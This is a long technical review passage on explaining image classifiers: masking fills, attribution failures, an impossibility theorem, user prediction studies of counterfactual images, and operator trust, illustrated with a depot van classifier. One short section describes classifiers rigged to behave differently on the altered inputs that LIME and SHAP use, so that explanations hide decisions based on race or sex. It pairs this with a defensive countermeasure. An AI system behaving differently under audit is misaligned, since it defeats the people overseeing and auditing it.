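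A vision transformer, the design behind many newer classifiers, can avoid this problem. It processes a picture as a set of patches, so software can leave patches out without putting anything in their place. The transformer in the same study kept most of its labels when patches were missing, and removing patches in the order LIME ranked them changed the label sooner than using any of the rival rankings. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more examples in which transformers label the reduced pictures correctly and ResNet-50 does not.

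The advantage depends on actually dropping the patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a transformer trained on brain scans and filled the hidden patches with black. Blacking out irrelevant areas of one scan changed the network's label from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The errors leaned consistently towards "healthy", even when the group avoided hiding the patches most likely to contain a tumour. An attribution map made from these scores would mark healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour.

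Retraining a network on pictures with missing patches largely removes the problem, as Jain and colleagues found when they hid half the patches during training. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and a depot that buys its classifier from a supplier can't do it. Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation, which leaves the network unchanged and passes its scores through an added linear step. They train this step so that the label for a masked picture matches the label for the full one. If masking lowers the score for "tumor" by 2 on average, the step can add 2 back. In their medical tests, this often reduced the bias as much as retraining did. But the step receives only the scores, so it cannot distinguish a mask that hid the tumor from one that hid something else but produced the same scores. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role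 of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) takes a related approach. It reports that networks' probabilities are badly calibrated on the altered pictures that explanation tools use, and that recalibrating them makes the explanations more robust.

### Choosing what goes in the gap

Replacing black or grey with another fill can change which attribution methods rank best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared 11 fills, including noise, blurred or shuffled pixels and single colours. With each fill, they ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly the classifier's score fell as the software hid the pixels each method had marked as important. The ranking changed with the fill for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They proved that it also changes for a plain weighted sum like the toy classifier. With zeros as the fill, occlusion and integrated gradients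 (a method that compares the picture with a reference picture) are among the best possible methods. If the software instead adds random noise to the pixels, raw gradients and an averaged version of them do best.

Among the existing fills tested, those that removed more information also pushed the picture further from the training data. The proposed solution is to compute a fill image for each network, chosen so that the network's last layer receives only zeros. These images differ greatly from one network to another, so no single fill is neutral for every network.

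A factory example shows that the choice can reverse a practical conclusion. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) scores the explanations of four networks that inspect silicon wafers. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output as software hides pixels, starting with the most important, so lower is better.

| Network | Score with zeros as the fill | Score with blur as the fill |
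|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny's explanations are the best by a wide margin in one column and nearly the worst in the other. One reason to prefer zeros here is that a zero in a wafer map stands for empty background, but a street scene has no such natural empty value. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) finds the same kind of instability in flood detection from radar images, where the attributions shift as the settings of the occluding square change.

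Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, gave the most appealing answer. They argue that the right question is what the classifier would output, on average, if it had not seen the region:

output without the region = average of [output with the region filled in], over all plausible fills

One method gives each pixel its own probability of staying in the picture, samples many masks, uses a generative model to fill the gaps with content that matches the surroundings, and adjusts the probabilities. It ends with a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the classifier's score high, and takes about a minute per picture.

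On 1,971 photographs, the strongest generator produced maps with the smallest share of marked pixels outside the box around the object. A smaller share does not necessarily mean a more accurate map, because a network that recognises boats by the water should get a map that marks the water. In another test, on 1,533 photographs, removing the pixels marked by the study's maps lowered the score faster than removing those marked by rival methods. The same generator filled the gaps in that test, which may have favoured the study's method, but maps made with two simpler context-based fills also beat those made with blur or random colours.

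The method depends on a plausible fill removing the information the classifier was using. Picard and colleagues give a case where the fill doesn't remove it. Suppose a network labels a dog "husky" only because there is snow in the background. If the software hides the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the picture. The score stays high, so the snow appears unimportant on the map.

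Light is an even harder case, because almost every region of a photograph contains evidence of it. Suppose the software hides the van's sunlit side panel in the noon photograph. The road is bright and the shadows are sharp, so a good generator fills in another sunlit panel with a value of about 0.6, and a better generator restores the noon light more faithfully. The toy's margin does not change, so the panel gets an attribution of zero, even though dimming it by 0.1 would reduce the margin to zero.

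Newer generators are more likely to recreate the hidden object as well. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses one to fill the areas that LIME hides, and widens each area so that no outline or other trace of the object remains for the generator to build on. The resulting explanations are better than those from ordinary LIME and from an earlier version with generated fills. The method would not help with lighting, because the rest of the image still shows the time of day.

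### A classifier that behaves differently under test

A classifier may behave differently on altered pictures than it does in use if those pictures look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone can exploit this. In their experiments, LIME and SHAP explanations made classifiers look harmless even though they decided purely on race or sex. The data were tables about people, such as criminal records and loan applications, so the experiments do not show how easily this could happen with photographs. Sridhar and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a general risk of explanations that depend on unusual inputs.

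The finding matters most when the classifier's supplier has a reason to hide something. A buyer can respond by testing the classifier on ordinary inputs. At the depot, these are photographs the gate camera takes during normal work, with the floodlight on and off, because nothing marks them as a test. Photographs darkened with software give weaker protection, since the darkening may leave detectable traces such as missing shades or unnaturally low noise.

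### A constant that changes the map and leaves the output alone

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found a fault that arises when the same constant is added to every input, which looks like a uniform change of brightness. It can occur without any regions being hidden or anyone intending to mislead.

Consider one neuron in a network's first layer. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

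z = w · x + b₁

Here x lists the pixel values and w the weights. Now add a fixed picture m to every input, so that x becomes x + m, and build a second network whose bias is b₂ = b₁ − w · m. Its neuron computes

w · (x + m) + b₂ = w · x + w · m + b₁ − w · m = w · x + b₁

This is exactly what the first neuron computed. If every neuron in the first layer gets its own correction, the later layers receive the same numbers as before. The two networks then have the same output and gradients for every photograph.

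Some attribution maps still differ. One common method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which has changed from x to x + m. Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this with two handwritten-digit classifiers, both 98.3% accurate. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same values minus 1. Their maps of raw gradients were identical, but their maps of gradient times pixel value differed. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the reference was a black picture, which shifts along with the data, and different maps when the reference was a picture of zeros. When the group used a chequered pattern as the constant m, the pattern appeared in the maps from most of the attribution methods, although it had no effect on either network's output.

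In the toy classifier, gradient times pixel value gives 10 × 0.6 = 6 for the bright patch and −10 × 0.2 = −2 for the dark one. If we subtract 1 from both pixels, they become −0.4 and −0.8. The weights of 10 and −10 cancel the shift, so the bias can stay at −3 and the margin is still 1.0, but the attributions are now −4 and 8. The two pairs of attributions match the black and white rows of the earlier table. Subtracting 1 made zero stand for white instead of black, so the method switched from comparing with black to comparing with white. The fault that Kindermans and colleagues found therefore seems to be another form of the fill problem, in which nobody consciously chose the fill.

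The proof compares two networks with different biases, whereas the depot has one network whose biases stay fixed while the light changes. The proof therefore doesn't show that a classifier ignores brightness or that its response curve is unreliable. The toy classifier is a special case because its weights happen to cancel. The earlier classifier, with margin 6.67b − 3, is more typical. Brightening its input by 0.1 raises the margin from 1.0 to 1.67, and the margin would stay at 1.0 only if someone also changed the −3 to −3.67.

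A response curve depends only on a network's outputs, so the two networks in the proof have the same curve. This requires the engineer to edit the photograph before the shift, as with any normalisation. For example, multiplying a bright patch's original value of 0.6 by 0.75 dims it to 0.45. The shift subtracts 1, which turns 0.6 into −0.4, and multiplying that by 0.75 gives −0.3. This corresponds to 0.7 on the original scale, so an edit meant to dim the patch has made it brighter.

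Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to remove this kind of shift before it reaches the network, but they warn that normalisation does not protect against every transformation. A simpler precaution is to identify the reference image next to every map that uses one.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for some purposes, even a better fill or reference would not be enough. They ask whether a person can use an attribution to predict how the output would respond to a change in one feature, for instance whether more brightness would raise or lower the score.

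Their main theorem applies under four conditions:

- The attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the reference inputs. Each row of the toy's table adds up to 4, because the margin is 1.0 for the photograph and −3 for a picture filled with any single shade.
- The attributions are linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
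- The reference includes values outside the range that the person is asking about, such as black when the question concerns a 10% change.
- The possible models are varied enough to behave in any given way near this input and in a different way further off. Neural networks of a reasonable size satisfy this.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For such methods, the theorem states that

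guaranteed sensitivity + guaranteed specificity ≤ 1

Suppose someone uses an attribution to judge whether the classifier's score falls as the picture gets brighter. Sensitivity is the chance that they answer "yes" when it does, and specificity is the chance that they answer "no" when it does not. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee that these add up to more than 1, which is the sum for someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin.

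An example with a single feature, the brightness gain *a*, shows why. The photograph has a = 1, and the reference is a black picture with a = 0. The toy classifier's margin is 4a − 3, which rises from −3 in the black picture to 1 in the photograph. A second classifier's margin rises from −3 to 3 by a = 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 at a = 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 4 for brightness in both classifiers. Making the photograph 25% brighter raises the toy's margin to 2 but lowers the second classifier's to 0. Dimming it to a = 0.75 lowers the toy's margin to 0, where its label changes, but raises the second classifier's to 2. A person who sees only this attribution can't tell which classifier is in use.

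The theorem concerns guarantees and does not prove that every SHAP map of every real network is useless, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of three collections of small images, they trained ten networks, picked 20 test images and tried to predict how the output would respond to changes in individual pixels. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, but so were LIME and raw gradients, which the theorem does not cover. On data in tables, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image test was severe because one pixel rarely has much effect and people usually read a map by regions, so the results give more reason to distrust a map's individual pixels than its broad areas.

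The theorem leaves some methods untouched. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change, and for a purely linear model most attribution methods are reliable. The most useful exception is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect an effect of size ε somewhere in a range of width δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* runs at random points in the range detect it with probability

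1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The curve must rise to ε and fall back, so the effect takes up a certain share of the range. That share is 0.2 if the margin changes by at most 20 per unit of gain, the range is 0.5 wide and the effect ε is 1.0. Ten runs then detect the effect 89% of the time, and twenty runs 99%. Testing a feature with no effect never produces a false alarm.

The number of runs needed for direct testing grows exponentially with the number of features. In the group's own example, ten pixels require about 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%. Lighting is well suited to this approach because one number can describe a dimmer and two can describe the strengths of the sun and the sky. Direct testing still needs the bound on how fast the output can change, because without it a narrow dip could sit between any two tested points, as happened with the steering networks in fog and low sun.

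### Dim light and rain together

Two conditions that are each harmless alone can change the label when they occur together. Testing one factor at a time misses these cases, even with more runs.

Suppose dim light multiplies both patches of the toy image by 0.9, and drivers respond to it by switching on their headlights. On a dry road the headlights make no difference to the strip beneath the van. A wet road reflects them towards the camera and adds 0.1 to the dark patch. In full light the headlights are off, and rain changes neither patch. The margins are then:

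| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Full light | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dim light | 0.6 | −0.4 |

A tester who starts from a dry noon and changes one condition at a time would record a margin of 0.6 in dim light and 1.0 in rain, with the label still "van" in both cases. Adding the two effects gives a predicted margin of 0.6 for a dim, wet evening, but the true margin is −0.4 and the label is "car". The difference of 1.0 is the interaction between dim light and rain.

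Recording margins as well as labels revealed both causes in the earlier example of the sun and the floodlight, but it isn't enough here because rain alone leaves the margin at 1.0.

SHAP accounts for combinations of conditions but reduces each condition's effect to one number. Dim light lowers the margin by 0.4 if it comes first and by 1.4 if the road is already wet, which averages 0.9. Rain lowers it by 0 if it comes first and by 1.0 if the light is already dim, which averages 0.5. The two averages add up to the total fall of 1.4. But an operator who reads that rain lowers the margin by 0.5 would expect it to do some harm at noon, when it has no effect.

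Vermeire and Martens make the same criticism of importance rankings for image regions, where one region may matter only because another is present. According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), attributions to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and scoring whole groups can help. For lighting, the equivalent of scoring a group is to report the four-cell table instead of two separate effects.

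Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions takes 1,024 runs for each photograph. Testing the original photograph, each condition alone and every pair takes 56 runs, and would have caught the failure on the wet evening. It would miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined. A depot can shorten the list further by leaving out combinations that never occur at its gate.

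Interactions also mean that one picture can have several correct counterfactual explanations. On the dim, wet evening, the label would have been "van" with a dry road (a margin of 0.6), with full daylight (1.0), or with the headlights off (0.6), so none of these conditions is the sole cause. The search algorithm of Vermeire and Martens can also find several explanations for one picture. It removes regions until the label changes, for example from "warplane" to "wing". If it finds several sets of regions of the same size, it reports the one whose removal lowers the original class's score most.

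That rule is reasonable for a researcher, but an operator needs a change that someone at the gate can make. Full daylight is the best of the three explanations by size of margin, but it is the least useful because it means waiting until morning. Asking the driver to turn off the headlights takes a few seconds. Software that shows only one counterfactual should therefore prefer this kind of change and indicate that other counterfactuals exist.

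### Which failures reach lighting tests

| Failure | Tests that hide regions | Tests that change the light |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pictures | Affected at almost any setting | Affected by extreme edits and flawed relighting |
| Arbitrary choice of fill | Affected | Not affected, as there is no gap to fill |
| Different behaviour under test | Affected | Affected, except with ordinary photographs |
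| A constant that the network cancels | Some attribution maps change | The response curve stays the same |
| The impossibility theorem | Applies to SHAP | Does not apply to direct tests |
| Interactions | Affected | Affected |

A moderately dimmed picture is much closer to the training data than one with a grid of black squares, since engineers often brighten and darken the training pictures at random. A gain of 0.05 is much more extreme, and a relighting model may add flaws that only the same-light control would reveal. The software could measure an edited picture's distance from the training data as Picard and colleagues do, by comparing its internal features in the network with those of the nearest training picture. If darkened noon photographs were much further from the training data than real photographs taken at dusk, the depot should not trust that part of the response curve.

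A lighting test doesn't require filling in a removed part of the image, but it does require choosing a formula for the change in light. Gain, offset and gamma gave the toy classifier different flip points, much as black, grey and white fills gave it different attributions. Evidence from outside the network can settle the choice of formula, because we can observe how the light at the gate changes on a real evening. It can't settle the choice of fill in the same way, because no real photograph shows a van with nothing where its windscreen should be.

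Interactions distort the results of lighting tests as much as those of region removal, and perhaps more, because conditions at dusk tend to change together. As the sun goes down, the camera lengthens its exposure, headlights come on, and the road may turn damp. A response curve made from a dry noon photograph varies only one of these conditions. The series of real photographs suggested earlier would include whichever combinations occur that evening, but it would not separate the effects of the individual conditions.

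## Whether counterfactual images help people predict a classifier

An operator can learn nothing from a counterfactual explanation even when it describes the classifier correctly. Suppose the depot's software shows an operator the dusk photograph beside a brighter version that the classifier labels "van". If the operator has learned how the classifier responds to light, they should be able to predict its label for the next van that arrives at dusk. Researchers call this ability simulatability and test it by asking people to predict a classifier's outputs.

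### How a prediction test works

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, set out a careful version of the test:

1. Participants study some images, each with the classifier's label and an explanation.
2. They then see new images without labels or explanations, and predict what the classifier will output for each.
3. A separate group does the same, but studies the images and labels without explanations.

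The usefulness of the explanation is the first group's accuracy divided by the second group's. If people who had studied relit photographs correctly predicted the depot classifier's output 80% of the time, and people who had studied only photographs and labels did so 64% of the time, the score would be 1.25.

A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's label, even when that label is wrong. If the classifier labels 85% of vans correctly at dusk, a participant who knows nothing about the classifier can therefore score 85% by naming the vehicle. In the tasks where participants could recognise the objects themselves, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which reduces the score from naming the object to 50%.

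Hiding the explanation during the test matters just as much, because the explanation can give away the answer. For example, a brighter picture captioned "now labelled 'van'" would reveal that the original label was something else. Participants could then score perfectly without learning anything they could apply to another image.

Some researchers test the same people before and after they see explanations, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of language models. Colin and colleagues prefer separate groups because people may improve through practice alone.

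Asking people whether they liked an explanation is easier than testing whether it helps them predict the classifier. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals for tables of data on qualities such as how satisfying they were. But people can like a wrong explanation because it is simple or agrees with what they already believed. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), described below, participants rated their understanding of an explanation method at an average of 3.8 after the task, close to "good", and 3.5 after learning how they had scored.

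### What people learn from attribution maps

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and tested six kinds of attribution map on three tasks, with about 30 people in each group. Everyone completed three rounds, each with five study images and seven test images. One group studied irrelevant maps, which marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier, to check whether people improve merely because they have something extra to look at. The table gives each group's accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

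| Task | No explanation | Irrelevant map | Best attribution map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Two families of leaf | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A map that highlights the snow makes this fairly obvious, and the best map, from a method called Grad-CAM, raised participants' accuracy by 21 points. None of the six maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows people where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, participants still don't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is tentative because there were only three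 tasks, which also differed in other ways.

They also compared these results with the usual automatic test of attribution maps, which hides the highlighted pixels and measures how much the classifier's score drops. Some maps that did best on this test were among the least useful to people, so a depot can't choose an explanation tool for its operators from such tests alone.

Kim and colleagues studied a task closer to the operator's, deciding whether a label is right. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using two kinds of heat map and two methods that match parts of an image to parts of training images. In one task, participants judged a single label shown with its explanation. With Grad-CAM heat maps of bird images, they accepted 72.4% of the correct labels and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If half the labels were wrong, they would have judged about 53% of them correctly, compared with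 50% by guessing.

In another task, participants saw maps for four possible labels, without the birds' names, and tried to pick the map for the correct label. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers instead asked which label the classifier had chosen, participants were right 53.6% of the time even on images it got wrong. The maps evidently contained some information about the classifier's choice but almost none about whether that choice was correct.

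These studies had no group without explanations, because with the names removed such a group would have had no basis for its answers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that *HIVE* asks people for ratings that are too fine-grained and does not show the part-matching methods as they actually work. That criticism does not affect the Grad-CAM results. But neither *HIVE* nor the study by Colin and colleagues tested counterfactual images, which can show people what to look for as well as where to look.

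### Counterfactual images against a grid of examples

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared counterfactual images with a very simple aid, a grid of 50 images sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured each class. They invented two animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs, so that nobody would have prior knowledge of them. The researchers also made colour and block shape partly predict the class in the training images, and the network learned to use both.

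They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. Each person saw one kind of explanation and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. This task differs from predicting labels but tests similar knowledge, since someone who doesn't know that colour matters cannot predict what a change of colour will do. Average accuracy was 84.5% with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the grid, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group saw highlighted "concepts" that software had extracted from the network, and scored 32.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

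The averages hide large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Labels that flip when it changes | Correct answers with counterfactuals | Correct answers with the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Animal's colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | about 3.5% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
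| Background colour (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% |

Counterfactuals helped most with the animal's colour, which people often missed in the grid. Many participants expected a relevant colour to separate the classes completely, so they dismissed colour when they saw blue animals in both classes. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it shows one animal changing colour as the score changes.

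The counterfactuals changed the background only slightly, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the relevant attributes. But 21 people noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues used a network that can run backwards from its own features to an image, so the changes did not come from a separate image generator. A relighting model that slightly altered the van's paint could similarly lead an operator to think the paint affected the classifier's output.

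Those 12 people had some grounds for their answer, however, because changing the background flipped 2.6% of the labels, not far below the 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its flips went in no consistent direction, whereas rounder blocks tended to push the score towards "Stretchy". An operator may care about both kinds of effect, since both can change the label.

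In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), people predicted a classifier's labels for 60 images. Seeing similar images as examples helped them predict the classifier's labels but made their own labels less accurate. An operator needs both skills, since overruling a label requires knowing what is at the gate.

### Counterfactual X-rays and animals with added stripes

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, found a much larger benefit. Their classifier labelled chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. They analysed the answers of 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant predicted the classifier's label for 12 X-rays, half of which it had labelled wrongly. A slider gradually turned the X-ray into a counterfactual image or a version with a heat map made by LIME or LRP. LRP traces the classifier's score back through the network's layers.

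People who saw counterfactuals predicted the classifier far better than people who saw heat maps. Their average accuracy was about 1.5 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly 93% of the people with counterfactuals did better than the average person with a heat map.

But participants could use the slider while making their predictions, so the explanation could reveal the answer. If the slider made the lungs cloudier, the classifier must have labelled the original healthy. A participant could work this out each time without learning how cloudy a lung must be to change the label.

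Another result is harder to explain this way. After the predictions, participants wrote down what they thought the classifier paid attention to. People who had seen counterfactuals more often gave the right answer, which was the cloudiness of the lungs. Their advantage was smaller here, at 0.85 of the spread when compared with LRP and 0.66 when compared with LIME. Many people in the heat-map groups named places instead, such as the spine or the abdomen.

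The questionnaires also show that reported trust is a poor substitute for measuring how well people predict the classifier. Participants who saw counterfactuals reported more trust than those who saw LRP explanations, but not significantly more than the LIME group, even though the LIME group was much worse at predicting the classifier. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified.

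Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, tried to measure justified trust directly, defining it as how well a person can anticipate when a classifier will be right or wrong. An operator needs this knowledge for calibrated trust, but may have it and not act on it.

The explanations list a few visible features that would change the network's label if added or removed, illustrated with patches from other images. For example, a dog would need stripes for the network to label it "thylacine", an extinct striped marsupial. The software chooses which features to show by estimating what the user already understands. Participants studied 25 images and then predicted the network's labels for eight new ones without seeing explanations for them.

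Among people with no background in computer vision, the score was 72.1% with these explanations, 50.9% with the region-copying method of Goyal and colleagues, 46.1% with LIME and 21.4% with labels alone. Random guessing would have scored 6.6%. Each group had only 12 people, who gave 96 answers in total, so chance could move a score by about ten points either way. The advantage over labels alone is much larger than that margin, but the gain from tailoring the explanation to the user, from 69.1% to 72.1%, falls within it.

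More seriously, Akula and colleagues removed confusing features and explanations by hand because they found no automatic way to do it. Their result therefore shows what carefully selected explanations can achieve, but software at a depot would have to produce each explanation on the spot, with nobody to check it.

Goyal and colleagues also tested their method on people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews that experiment, in which 26 people learned to identify birds. Participants scored 77.8% with counterfactual regions, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% with no explanation. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. The same review cites a survey in which only 7% of papers on counterfactual methods had tested competing methods on users.

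### What people change and algorithms do not

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* also describes an experiment in which people made the counterfactuals. A group at University College Dublin gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had mislabelled. The students saw the wrong and right labels for each digit and edited the image to help the network label it correctly. In a smaller pilot, five people did the same with 30 doodles, such as helicopters and pizzas. Four algorithms, including the search by Wachter and colleagues, then produced counterfactuals for the same images.

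People made larger changes to the digits than three of the four algorithms did, and this was true even of the half of the students who were told to make the smallest change that would work. People's edited digits also looked more like typical members of the new class. The network gave them an average probability of 0.94 for the new label, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' versions.

The doodles show most clearly how people's changes differed from the algorithms'. When the network labelled a helicopter "mushroom", people drew in the rotor blades, while the algorithms altered scattered pixels, often too slightly to see. People also added things more often than they erased them.

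The experiment doesn't quite establish the group's conclusion that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical examples of the other class, because the students never saw the algorithms' images. The group also averaged all the human edits of each image before comparing them with the algorithms' output, which could have made the edits look more typical than any one person's drawing. Nobody tested whether either kind of counterfactual helped people predict the network's output.

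A typical example may be the wrong thing to show an operator. A picture of the van at noon is easy to understand, but the operator already knows that the classifier works at noon. A picture just past the flip point, with the floodlight at slightly over two thirds of its power, shows how much light is enough. Software could show both, with a few steps in between, as the slider did for the X-rays.

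The students' editing tool could only add and remove pixels. It had no brightness control, so they could not have made a counterfactual image with different lighting.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared counterfactuals with different things. Sixt and colleagues found almost no overall benefit because people did well with the grid of examples. If they had compared counterfactuals only with highlighted concepts, they would have reported an advantage of 52 points. Mertes and colleagues compared counterfactuals only with heat maps, so we can't tell from their study whether people would have done just as well with a page of labelled X-rays.

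The difficulty of the task also limits how much an explanation can help. With the grid, 93.0% of people already knew that block shape mattered, which left little room for improvement. Only 59.2% knew that colour mattered, and counterfactuals added 23 points. In the study by Akula and colleagues, people who saw only labels scored 21.4%, so a good explanation had far more room to help. A task can also be so hard that an explanation makes no difference, as with attribution maps of the two foxes.

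People also seem to benefit more when they can put the altered factor into words. "Cloudier", "striped" and "snow in the background" are easier to remember and apply to a new image than a subtle difference in the shape of a fox's ear. No study varied only how easily the factor could be described, so the pattern could have other causes. If being easy to describe does help, lighting changes should have an advantage, since anyone can say that a scene is darker or that the sun is lower. But light affects everything in a photograph, and people may struggle to tell a change of light from a change of paint. Participants in the concept group of the block-animal study had a similar problem because colour and shape occupied the same part of the image.

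### The missing test with light

No published study appears to have shown people lighting counterfactuals and then asked them to predict a classifier's labels in new light. The evidence for lighting is therefore indirect, and recent work covers only parts of the question:

- *Feature salience* (2026) trained classifiers on images in which many animals were darkened and many vehicles lightened, but it examined the effect on explanation maps, not on people.
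- In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026), 19 people compared pictures in which a model had turned a lamp on or off. They judged the quality of the edits, with no classifier involved.
- *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) let 24 people choose an edit to a photograph of a bird and see the predicted label update. The same design would suit a dimmer control, but the explanations were mock-ups, so the study could not test what people learn about a real classifier.
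- *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) did ask people to predict a real classifier's labels, also for birds, but did not vary the light.

Operators can't always predict a classifier's output from how well they can see the image themselves. *PsyPhy* (2016) compared 24 people with the image classifiers of the time on altered images. People did better than the classifiers in most cases, but worse when the experimenters lowered the contrast or raised the brightness. An operator who can barely make out a washed-out van might therefore wrongly assume that the classifier can't recognise it either.

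The missing experiment would not be hard to design. One group would study vans in several kinds of light, each with a lighting counterfactual. Another would study the same number of real photographs from the gate, sorted by the classifier's margin, because counterfactuals need to outperform a grid of examples. Both groups would then predict the labels of new vans in new light without seeing any explanations. The light should change the label for half of the test vans, so that someone who always answers "no change" scores 50%. The researchers should also ask participants which factors affect the label, and include some that don't, such as the paint, to check whether flaws in the relit pictures had misled them.

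The participants should be operators, or at least people who have practised the job. Those in the studies above were mostly students and online workers, who did not have to act on the classifier's labels and had nothing to lose from a wrong one. Cost is not much of an obstacle, as Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one kind of explanation with their grid would cost about £1,400.

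## What happens when operators are told why an aid errs

An operator who can predict a classifier's labels may still use them badly, for instance by overruling correct labels all evening after seeing two wrong ones. Psychologists began studying such decisions well before modern image classifiers existed, in experiments with autopilots, factory controls and target detectors, which they call automated aids. Few of these experiments involve light, but some tested how learning why an aid makes mistakes affects people's trust in it, and a counterfactual explanation gives people similar information.

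### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as opening the gate because the label is "van". In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the classifier but ignore it because looking out of the window is faster than checking the screen, or distrust it but rely on it because six vans are waiting. Measuring reliance therefore requires recording what operators do, not just asking them about trust.

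Lee and See take the terms misuse and disuse from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on an automated aid when one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when one should, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

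Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that is too high for the aid's reliability and "distrust" for trust that is too low. They call how closely trust follows changes in what the aid can do "resolution", and whether trust changes with the situation "temporal specificity". If an operator trusts the labels equally at noon and dusk, that trust may match the classifier's average accuracy but still be too low at noon and too high at dusk.

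### What knowing the conditions is worth

Suppose an aid labels 95% of vehicles correctly by day and 65% at dusk. An operator looking out of the window gets 80% right at both times. Of every 1,000 vehicles, 800 arrive by day and 200 at dusk.

| Operator's rule | Correct by day | Correct at dusk | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the aid | 760 | 130 | 890 |
| Never rely on it | 640 | 160 | 800 |
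| Rely by day only | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Rely at dusk only | 640 | 130 | 770 |

An operator who knows only that the aid is right 89% of the time should always rely on it, since the operator's own accuracy is 80%. Knowing the aid's accuracy in each kind of light raises overall accuracy to 92%. This cuts the errors from 110 to 80, and all 30 avoided errors are at dusk.

A general loss of trust in the aid leads to more wrong decisions. If the operator notices the mistakes at dusk and starts ignoring half the labels at random, at all hours, they gain 15 correct decisions at dusk but lose 60 by day. The total falls to 845, which is lower than if they had never noticed the mistakes.

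Whether an operator should rely on the aid at dusk depends on the operator's own accuracy as well as the aid's. If the operator could identify only 60% of vehicles at dusk, the aid would be more accurate than the operator at both times, and switching would bring no benefit. This could easily happen, since people in the *PsyPhy* study did worse than classifiers on low-contrast images. In that case, an operator who was correctly told that the classifier is unreliable at dusk, and ignored its labels as a result, would make more mistakes.

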